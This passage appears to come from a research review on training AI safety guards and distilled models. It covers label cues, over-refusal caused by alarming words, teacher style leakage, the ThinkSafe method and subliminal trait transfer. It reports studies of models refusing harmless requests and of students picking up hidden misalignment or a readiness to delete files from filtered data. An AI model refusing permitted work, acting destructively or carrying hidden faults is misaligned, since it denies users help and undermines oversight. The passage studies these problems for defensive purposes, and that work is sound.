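The traces may have taught the cue. When a response refuses and its label is "unharmful", the obvious justification is that the assistant declined to help. That reason is true and persuasive, and a student can learn to write it whenever a response contains refusal wording. Islam and Surdeanu had already objected that GuardReasoner's traces are not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. A reviewer who found the explanation convincing could not tell whether the guard's verdict took the rest of the response into account.

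Of the two guards trained on Aegis2.0 data, one learned from reasoning traces and the other from labels alone. Neither showed much of the weakness, which suggests that the examples matter more than whether they include reasoning.

Sreedhar and colleagues are more optimistic about reasoning. They trained a guard on 500 examples with reasoning traces, repeated 50 times, and it performed within 3% of a guard trained on the full set. They took this as a sign that reasoning guards are more robust to overfitting. But a random 500 examples contain the same cues as the full set, and a standard benchmark doesn't separate harm from the wording that usually accompanies it. So although the result shows that a guard can learn from little data, it doesn't show which features the guard learned.

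### Alarming words in harmless requests

Surface cues also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it contains a word that usually appears in harmful ones. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused, replaced one alarming word with a synonym, and asked again. Refusals fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

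The test set, OR-Bench Hard, consists of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. Zhang and colleagues also note they haven't shown that safety training causes the sensitivity.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed the problem during training. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. As the models learned to refuse harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts with similar wording, eventually more than 20% of them. Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximation for the effect of one training example on another prompt:

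$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

Here $x$ is a harmful prompt in the training data, $x'$ is another prompt, and $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts would change the model's parameters. If "How do I kill a Python process?" has a high $K$ with real threats, training the model to refuse a threat also makes it more likely to refuse this question. $K$ between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes started high and hardly changed during training, so ordinary fine-tuning didn't teach the models to tell them apart.

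Guard models make similar mistakes. Tasawong and colleagues gave WildGuard meaningless strings made of words common in its harmful training prompts. It flagged these strings more often than strings of random words, and more often as they grew longer.

They then tried to subtract the influence of alarming words when the guard was in use. They shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and lowered the guard's score for the original in proportion to its score for the shuffled version. At full strength, this correction raised precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. The same correction for words associated with safety raised recall slightly and lowered precision to 65.1%. Alarming words are often real evidence of harm, so a guard that discounts them everywhere misses more harmful prompts. It has to learn from its training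 examples when these words indicate harm.

### Pairs that change one feature

Pairs of examples with similar wording but different labels can help teach students the difference. The filing cabinet request could be paired with this one: "My colleague lost the key to his filing cabinet and it's locked. How do I get it open without him knowing?" Both mention a lost key and a lock, so a student can't use those words to tell them apart. Other pairs can change the wording but keep the label. "Tell me how to open my locked filing cabinet" is a command, but it is as harmless as the original question.

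*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a scheme of 2,940 narrow subcategories in which each harmful one has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. Arson, for example, is paired with fire investigation. A model writes both prompts in a pair at once, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt, so neither the writer nor the style should reveal the label. The pipeline also corrects for length, because models tend to write longer prompts than they are asked for. Nearly half of the 1.26 million examples are harmless prompts close to a harmful subject.

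The smallest HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks and flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. Those are good results for its size, but they can't be credited to the pairs alone, since HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in its categories, amount of data and coverage of 46 languages. Pairing can also create new cues. If every harmless counterpart mentions teaching, journalism or an investigation, a student may learn that stating a respectable purpose makes a request safe. HaloGuard's data includes harmful prompts disguised with such claims, which should weaken that cue.

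Lu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, comparing ordinary refusal training with two methods that use harmless look-alikes from XSTest, a public set of such prompts. The first method adds the look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. The second begins with a contrastive stage, which pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts from the same class and pushes those of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. The table shows the average percentage of harmless look-alikes that each model answered on four other test sets.

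| Model | Refusal training only | Look-alikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 82 | 82 | 92 |

Adding look-alikes helped only one of the three models, while the contrastive stage improved all three by 10 points or more. The two larger models handled harmful prompts about as safely as before, and the smallest handled them more safely. Accuracy fell on some general knowledge tests, by up to 6 points for the Llama model.

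Adding harmless look-alikes may still help. XSTest has only 250 of them, so they made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, compared with nearly half of HaloGuard's. The harmful prompts in the contrastive stage also came from a different dataset and weren't matched to the look-alikes by topic, so the model could have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart, though the gains on other test sets suggest that it learned more than that. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by checking for words on a list, which also relies on surface wording and could miss an unusually phrased refusal.

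The evidence for pairs in which only the intent changes is weaker. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states to detect harmful requests. Their score for ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10 when telltale words were removed. Chance would give 0.5, so the probes ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Training on pairs with shared vocabulary made the probes much more robust, but this result comes from a pilot study. DT-Guard's intent labels aim at the same distinction but helped only slightly.

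### Balancing tone and label

Pairs deal with one topic at a time. A developer can also count each combination of tone and label across the whole dataset, as Feng and colleagues did, and fill the gaps. Giving more weight to rare examples works only if there are enough of them. WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals to reweight. GuardReasoner's data has 114, but each would have to count about 172 times to match the unharmful refusals, and the student would probably memorise them.

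Creating the missing examples is difficult because well-behaved models don't produce them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar problem with monitors that detect harm from a model's internal states. The researchers followed an earlier recipe that adds harmful requests the model had answered, so that the monitor could learn to distinguish harm from refusal. But the models answered so few harmful requests that, in 14 of the 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful training examples were still ones the model had refused, and harm and refusal remained confounded.

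Adding safe responses that don't sound like refusals is easier. Such responses make up only 18% of the unharmful responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, and 13% in GuardReasoner's data. Gemma's redirections add some to Aegis2.0. Ghosh and colleagues report that including Gemma's responses improved their guard's results on standard tests, but they added plain refusals at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

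Using several generators makes it harder for a student to use one model's writing habits to predict the label. The problem remains if permissive models write most of the harmful examples and cautious models write most of the safe ones. WildGuardMix drew on eight models and still had an empty combination. Each generator needs to write both harmful and safe examples, or a single model can write all of them, as HaloGuard's does. The evidence for either arrangement is indirect, because these datasets differ in many other ways.

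### Testing on text that people wrote

A test set from the same pipeline as the training data will usually contain the same cues, and a student that relies on them will score well. Rao and colleagues had people label WildGuard's test set, but its prompts and responses came from the same synthetic process as most of the training data. Human labels can't expose a shortcut if the test has no examples on which the shortcut fails. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant make the same point about judge models. If 80% of the safe responses in a test contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies could still match human labels closely. In their experiments, the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the most robust. Panels of judges were more robust than single ones, but even the best panel was affected by such cues.

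ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, is a harder test. Islam and Surdeanu trained a plain classifier with 304 million parameters on WildGuardMix. Its F1 was 87.1% on WildGuardMix's own test set and 59.3% on ToxicChat. When trained on ToxicChat instead, the same classifier scored 74.5% on ToxicChat and 66.3% on WildGuardMix. Both versions did worse on the dataset they weren't trained on, so WildGuardMix's synthetic style can't be the whole explanation. The two datasets also differ in subject matter and in what their labellers considered harmful.

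Tasawong and colleagues tried to connect such drops to particular words. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, where the safe prompts are mostly questions like those in its training data, and 57.4% on ToxicChat, where they aren't. This comparison exaggerates the effect of wording because harmful prompts are much rarer in ToxicChat, which alone lowers precision. The XSTest results are also evidence against WildGuard using a simple keyword rule. The harmful prompts there are phrased as questions too and contain even more of the words associated with safety in WildGuard's training data, but WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them.

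Text written by people also has gaps. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated test questions about self-harm and medical advice from detailed lists of topics and published accounts of real harms. Across four assistants, these questions produced failure rates up to five times as high as those from existing questions written by people. The higher rates may mean only that the questions are harder, and the automated judge was wrong in 60 of the 700 cases people checked. But a guard that has been tested only on human-written questions, and passed, could still fail in ways nobody thought to test. A developer can use both kinds of test and report results for harmless requests with alarming words separately from those for harmful requests with mild wording, because an average over the whole set can hide errors on either group.

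## Whether the teacher's manner of writing helps or harms the student

A teacher model's trace for the filing cabinet request contains a judgement written in a particular style. The teacher might open with "Okay, let's see", put the two readings in a bulleted list, and write "wait" before checking whether the cabinet is really the user's. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce all of this. Style leakage occurs when the student picks up the teacher's wording, format or tone along with, or instead of, its judgement.

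Vocabulary and layout are the parts of the teacher's style that matter least, because a student can learn to write "dual-use" or number its points without judging any differently. Length matters more, because a longer trace gives the student more computation before its verdict. Hedging words such as "perhaps" can express real doubt or only imitate it. The habit of writing "wait" is the hardest to classify, because writing the word can lead a model to recheck a step it would otherwise have skipped.

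*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures how alike pairs of tool-using models are in wording, such as their opening and closing phrases, and in structure, such as repeated templates and the choice between lists and paragraphs. It treats close matches as signs of distillation. The classifier that told students apart in the preference leakage experiments also suggests that students pick up some of their teacher's style. Neither measurement shows whether they also learn the teacher's judgement.

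### Students that copied the manner without the ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's own, because the students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the students had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

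Those students answered directly, but students that learn from reasoning traces can fail in a similar way. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that small models fine-tuned on mathematics learn more about the format of a solution than about the mathematics. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe small models that learned to reflect from a large model and couldn't stop. One was asked to say that its major was computer science without using either word. It kept proposing new angles, each introduced by "alternatively" or "wait", and never answered.

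The student produced ineffective outputs more often when Yin and colleagues used long traces for preference training than when they used short ones. The rates were 28.4% and 16.2% on a mathematics test, and 32.3% and 1.9% on instructions in Chinese. However, short traces did worse on the hardest mathematics test, and early experiments with supervised fine-tuning showed no such effect of length.

A student may also copy the length of its teacher's reasoning without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that teachers put more effort into problems that people find harder (a correlation of 0.64), while distilled students largely lost this pattern. A student trained on safety data might, with the same fault, reason at length about a plainly harmless request and only briefly about a borderline one.

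### Habits that do useful work

Other experiments suggest that copying a style can itself improve a student. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied about 17,000 successful traces from a leading reasoning model. The traces kept returning to earlier steps, and four kinds of phrase marked the places where they did: noticing an error ("Wait"), checking a result ("Let me check"), trying another approach ("What if"), and drawing ideas together ("Now I see how"). At least three of the four kinds appeared in 96.1% of the traces.

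The researchers then wrote a prompt describing these phrases and the stages of reasoning they connect, and gave it to GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained as a reasoning model. The resulting traces imitated a reasoning model's style, but their content came from a weaker model. DeepSeek-R1, which is a reasoning model, wrote the comparison set. Both teachers had up to five attempts at each question, and the researchers kept only traces with correct answers, about 18,000 per set.

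They also made two altered sets. In one, GPT-4o-mini changed the imitation traces to end in wrong answers. The other contained only the questions and answers. The table gives the students' percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
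| Imitation traces with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Imitation traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitation traces gave the two smaller students 87% and 95% of the improvement they got from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and gave the largest student 54%. On the olympiad-style AIME problems, the largest student solved 46.7% after this training, while GPT-4o solved 16.7% with the same prompt, so the students can't have been copying GPT-4o's ability alone. The trained students also wrote much longer answers, which probably let them make more use of ability they already had.

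The students learned more than style, though. A model that writes "let me double-check" and then does so has changed its method as well as its tone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) supports this reading. It found words like "wait" and "maybe" throughout a distilled model's answers but almost nowhere in those of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and it links these words to trying other ideas and changing course.

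The wrong-answer result is also weaker than it looks because, as Lippmann and Yang point out, the altered traces stayed correct until the end. And they didn't train a student on GPT-4o's ordinary worked solutions, without the special phrases, so part of the gain could come from training on worked solutions of any kind.

### Correct traces that teach badly

If a teacher's manner of writing can help a student, it should also be able to harm one. Two groups have tested this as a way to stop competitors from training on the outputs of a company's model without permission. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite a teacher's traces so that they stayed coherent and kept their correct answers but were worse to learn from. Students trained on the rewritten traces lost up to 61.3% in accuracy,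 and stronger students lost more than weaker ones.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, changed the teacher's style by adjusting its internal activations as it wrote. Their four styles were dense jargon, an informal monologue that never backtracks, a digression into an irrelevant problem, and a false start that the teacher later corrects. The teacher's answers stayed largely correct, but students from several model families learned less from them.

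These are deliberate attempts to do damage, so they show how much a trace's presentation can matter but are weak evidence of how much an unfamiliar style usually harms the student. A digression or a false start also changes the content of the reasoning. The false start resembles the self-correction that helped Lippmann and Yang's students. Backtracking may help when it catches a real mistake and hurt when the teacher makes a mistake on purpose.

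*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm an ordinary teacher does to a student. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to teach programming to Qwen3-8B, which already reasons before it answers. In their own method, TESSY, the two models write each trace together. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. Each writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where one kind of writing changes to the other. The table gives accuracy on three programming tests, in per cent.

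| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.09 | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Teacher writes everything | 41.32 | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Teacher reasons, student answers | 47.90 | 24.36 | 12.50 |
| Student writes after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.50 | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| Student writes five versions, teacher picks one | 54.55 | 26.06 | 18.32 |
| Teacher and student write together (TESSY) | 62.87 | 36.69 | 25.43 |

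In TESSY, training on traces written entirely by a teacher much better at programming made the student worse. Training made the student much better when the teacher still supplied the substance but the student wrote its own connecting phrases. This is the clearest evidence that the teacher's style caused the harm.

Training on the student's own writing did no such harm when the teacher only picked the best version, but it barely helped either. Self-written data did lower the scores when the student saw the teacher's answer before writing. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure of self-distillation, but seeing the answer could equally explain the drop, since traces written with the answer in view also did harm in mathematics.

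Two other studies found that the best-looking data isn't always the best to learn from. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a stronger model's polished solutions earned higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions, but could train the small model worse. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a stronger model's traces with wrong final answers could train a student better than correct solutions written by people. Many of those traces contained sound steps, and they were closer to how the student would write. Paraphrasing the human solutions with a language model also made them more useful for training.

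### Why an unfamiliar manner might hurt

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, tested several explanations. The researchers trained students on other models' answers to general chat questions unrelated to the later tests. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some did much worse on competition mathematics. Training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the scores of Qwen students, so a weak teacher wasn't the whole explanation.

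The researchers think that the students had adopted a way of reasoning that they used poorly. Qwen models, for example, stopped setting out their mathematics in their usual format after learning from a small Llama model that rarely used it. A little further training on answers that the student had written before learning from the teacher usually restored most of the lost performance, even though those answers weren't about mathematics. This suggests that the earlier training hadn't destroyed the ability.

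They describe each piece of evidence as weak on its own, and they used only 200 problems per test. But the pattern fits other results. The way the small teachers reasoned may be part of why they damaged Pathmanathan and Huang's students. The pattern also suggests that a teacher's manner of writing can do less harm to a guard model that outputs only a label than to an assistant.

### Letting the student write its own safety data

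If another model's manner is the problem, the student could write its own data. *ThinkSafe* assumes that a model which complies with harmful requests often still knows that they are harmful, and that its training to be helpful hides this knowledge. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the student.
2. Give the copy each harmful prompt, preceded by a statement that the prompt is harmful and an instruction to refuse. Give it each harmless prompt with no addition.
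3. Discard any response that Llama Guard 3 judges unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining responses, without the added instruction.

The argument for this rests on KL divergence, the measure of distance between probability distributions that Pathmanathan and Huang also used. Let $p$ be the student's own distribution of responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of them that the filter accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any set of acceptable training responses with distribution $r$,

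$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

The left side measures how far the training data is from what the student would have written. The first term on the right is the distance that comes from removing unsafe responses, which every method has to do. The second term is zero only if the data matches the student's own accepted responses, so a teacher that writes differently increases the distance.

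Suppose a student complies with a harmful prompt 60% of the time, refuses curtly 30% of the time, and offers a safer alternative 10% of the time. The filter rejects the compliant responses and accepts the other 40%, so the unavoidable divergence from the student is $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92. Three-quarters of the accepted responses are curt refusals and one-quarter are safer alternatives. A teacher that writes these in the reverse proportions adds 0.55 to the divergence.

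ThinkSafe's added instruction also distorts the student's responses. If it pushed the student to 95% curt refusals, it would add about 0.14 of distortion. The method therefore stays closer to the student than a teacher does only when the instruction distorts the responses less than the teacher would. The paper states this as a condition and doesn't prove it for every case. Staying close to the student also preserves its faults as well as its abilities, and in this example the teacher's mixture would have been more helpful.

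How close the teacher's writing is to the student's own doesn't reliably predict performance either. The LessWrong researchers found only a weak relation between the damage to a student and how improbable the teacher's text was under that student model. Lists of numbers were even harder for the students to predict than chat answers, but did much less harm.

### Results against two teacher-written datasets

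The researchers compared ThinkSafe with two public datasets written by larger models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers in SafeChain, which has about 40,000 examples. ThinkSafe used SafeChain's prompts, so comparing the two changes who wrote the responses but keeps the prompts the same. The other dataset, STAR-1, has only 1,000 examples, which a judge model selected. It is the set of policy-based traces that Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested.

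The first number in each cell of the table is the safety average (lower is better), which is the mean of the harmful-response rates on three tests and the refusal rate on harmless prompts. The second number is the average accuracy on four reasoning tests (higher is better).

| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 48.22 / 44.95 | 45.27 / 39.86 | 41.92 / 41.69 | 29.65 / 43.97 |
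| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 35.27 / 64.87 | 37.58 / 60.93 | 25.61 / 65.02 | 17.38 / 64.39 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.58 / 74.47 | 31.64 / 73.93 | 20.36 / 74.62 | 5.05 / 77.18 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19.57 / 76.08 | 29.44 / 78.68 | 15.44 / 78.59 | 4.50 / 78.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 50.24 / 53.77 | 45.83 / 53.54 | 47.66 / 52.20 | 42.20 / 57.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 43.73 / 69.18 | 37.97 / 69.30 | 38.02 / 68.19 | 29.46 / 69.61 |
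| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 39.11 / 67.68 | 33.73 / 64.07 | 13.59 / 64.51 | 19.09 / 67.57 |

The safety results strongly favour ThinkSafe on the Qwen3 models. It made the 0.6-billion-parameter student much safer than SafeChain or STAR-1 did, and the student lost only one point in reasoning, compared with five for SafeChain and three for STAR-1. ThinkSafe's advantage in reasoning is less consistent at larger sizes. All three methods finished within 0.3 points of each other at 8 billion parameters, and STAR-1 was slightly ahead at 1.7 billion. STAR-1's text was far harder for the 1.7-billion-parameter student to predict than its own, yet the student reasoned no worse after training on it. The researchers do not report how much results varied between training runs, so gaps of a point or less may be noise.

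SafeChain is also a weak baseline. It made the three larger Qwen3 models less safe, and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate on one test of harmful requests from 4.5% to 39.0%. SafeChain's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, may have been less cautious than those students already were. If so, part of ThinkSafe's lead over SafeChain comes from the poor choice of teacher rather than from the mismatch in style.

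A student can also keep writing new responses as it learns, the general approach Erichson and Dong propose. The researchers tried a version of this on the smallest Qwen3. It scored 28.9 on safety and 45.7 on reasoning, slightly better than ThinkSafe on both, but took 37.2 hours, compared with about three for ThinkSafe.

### Swapping the writer

The fairest test of the mismatch is to change only which model writes the data. *ThinkSafe* did this with two students of similar size from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Each wrote safety data with the same instruction to refuse, then trained on the other's data.

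Both models lost reasoning ability, with Qwen3 losing 22.6 points. Two larger models from the same families also lost ability, whichever one was the teacher. The teacher's size therefore can't be the only cause, although Qwen3's loss may be partly because the other model was worse at reasoning.

The swap also shows that self-written data can improve safety less than an outside teacher's data. Qwen3's data raised the DeepSeek student's safety average by 14.3 points, compared with about 8 points from the student's own data. But Qwen3's data also weakened this student's reasoning, so a developer would have to decide whether safety or reasoning mattered more.

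A change of format can do harm even in the student's own writing. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the refusals but left it in the answers to harmless prompts, the reasoning score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 77.2 to 57.8. They suspect that switching between the two formats caused the drop, but they didn't test this separately.

### What the student can't supply

ThinkSafe's refusals are label-conditioned traces, because the student receives an instruction identifying each prompt as harmful before it reasons. The method depends heavily on this instruction. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a safety average of 21.3 after training (lower is safer), slightly worse than before training, compared with 4.5 for the full method.

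That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the label. The version without the instruction kept a prompt only if all five of the student's responses were safe. A prompt that the student handled safely half the time had a 3% chance of being kept, so most of the training data covered requests the student already refused. Keeping one safe response per prompt would have been a fairer test of label-blind data.

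So far, little evidence suggests that seeing the label made the students refuse indiscriminately. After training, they refused between 0.4% and 6.4% of harmless prompts in the main experiments, while STAR-1's students refused up to 22.4%. The harmless prompts in the training data, which the students answered without instruction, probably helped.

The filter removes unsafe compliance but not needless refusals, so a developer still has to check the labels on the prompts. If someone had wrongly put the filing cabinet request among the harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 would probably have accepted the student's refusal, because declining to help with a cabinet is harmless.

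Llama Guard 3 also scored the finished models on the three tests of harmful requests, so this study has the same blind spot as Pathmanathan and Huang's. Filtering with WildGuard instead gave almost the same scores, which makes it less likely that the students had only learned to produce what one filter accepts, but Llama Guard 3 was still used for the scoring.

Finally, the method can only draw out what the student already knows. The researchers say it may fail on a model with no earlier safety training, which might first need a teacher or reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student may be a partial example. After training on data it wrote itself, it still gave harmful responses to 26.5% of the prompts in one test, compared with 3.5% after training on STAR-1's teacher-written traces. However, the STAR-1 traces also made it refuse 12.0% of harmless prompts, compared with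 1.6% with its own data.

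## Whether hidden traits of the teacher pass through clean data

A teacher model may pass on more than its verbal habits, which a developer can strip out of a trace or avoid by having the student model write the connecting phrases itself. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data in which neither people nor models could find any sign of it. The paper came out in July 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. If the same thing happens in safety annotation, a teacher with a hidden fault could pass it on through a sound explanation of why the filing cabinet request is safe.

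### Owls, numbers and reasoning traces

Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest without the owl instruction. This student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did, and more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later replication with cats, in which the rate of naming the cat as favourite rose from 9.5% to as much as 39.0%.

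Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also spread through reasoning traces that a misaligned teacher wrote for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer and contained nothing misaligned, but the student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to open questions. Students of well-behaved teachers did not. This result matters most for annotation because the traces had passed the kind of quality check that developers rely on.

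The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues conclude that the data contains patterns specific to one model rather than hidden meanings that any model could learn.

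### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same parameters. A simple case shows the idea. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\delta$. On a prompt $x$, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

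$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore points at least partly towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the prompt $x$ is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its $J$ differs from the teacher's, so the product is no longer a square and the step can point either towards the teacher or away from it.

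The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It describes one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. It doesn't predict which of the teacher's traits will show up in the student. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl-loving teacher, which had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most follow-up studies train students with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it:

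$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the addition can change the matrix, and $\alpha$ scales the size of the addition. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B students on 10,000 examples each. The Qwen students' preference for cats was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.2% at rank 256. Preferences for other animals peaked at other ranks, and full fine-tuning transferred nothing. A Llama 3.1 student showed almost no effect at any rank.

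The effect also depended on the prompt. The rank-8 student had trained under Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model. With ChatGPT's system prompt instead, the student chose cats only 1.0% of the time. Switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, replied in November that the rise and fall with rank came from using the same learning rate at every rank, when low ranks need a much higher one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different examples, the fully fine-tuned student and students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly.

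Their explanation is that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that a fondness for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. More data has a similar effect because it makes memorising harder. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times produced less transfer in high-rank students than two passes over 25,800 examples. For each rank, they reported results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their main results show what can happen, not what a developer's usual settings would produce.

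In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with only 160 million parameters. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The finding about prompts has held up better. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the default prompt used in training. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on reasoning traces showed little of the teacher's preference until the test questions also asked for reasoning.

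This dependence on the prompt may offer little protection in practice, because a guard model normally runs with the same moderation instructions it was trained with.

### Transfer of unsafe behaviour

Three other studies from 2026 used traits closer to the ones that worry safety developers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, April) tested whether an agent's readiness to delete things would pass to its student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, June) measured how much of a teacher's loss of caution passes to the student. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August) varied the amount of data.

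| Study | Main students | Training | Control student learned from | Unsafe behaviour, student against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, rank 16 | A teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions | 24.9% against 4.9% |
| König and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | LoRA, rank 16, on compressed weights | The unaltered teacher, on the same prompts | 33% against 2% |
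| König and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | The same | The same | 60% against 6% |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | The same teacher without the harmful instruction | 33.7% against 2.0% |

Dang and colleagues trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. They then had it write plans for harmless tasks, discarded every plan containing words such as "delete", "remove" or "purge", and trained students on the rest. They tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. When students had to commit to a plan at once, they chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. But a control student, whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, reached 16.4%, so some of the rise came from learning to write short, decisive plans. Letting students investigate first brought the controls almost back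 to normal, and the table gives the results for that setting.

Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test. The student may also have learned from which tasks were missing, because the filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. A second model checked the remaining plans for any hint of deletion and removed one in 1,200, which didn't reduce transfer.

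König and colleagues weakened their teachers by subtracting the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. The teachers then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and students trained on the answers. The transfer ratio is the student's rise in harmful answers divided by the teacher's. For the most heavily altered Qwen teacher, it was

$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61.$$

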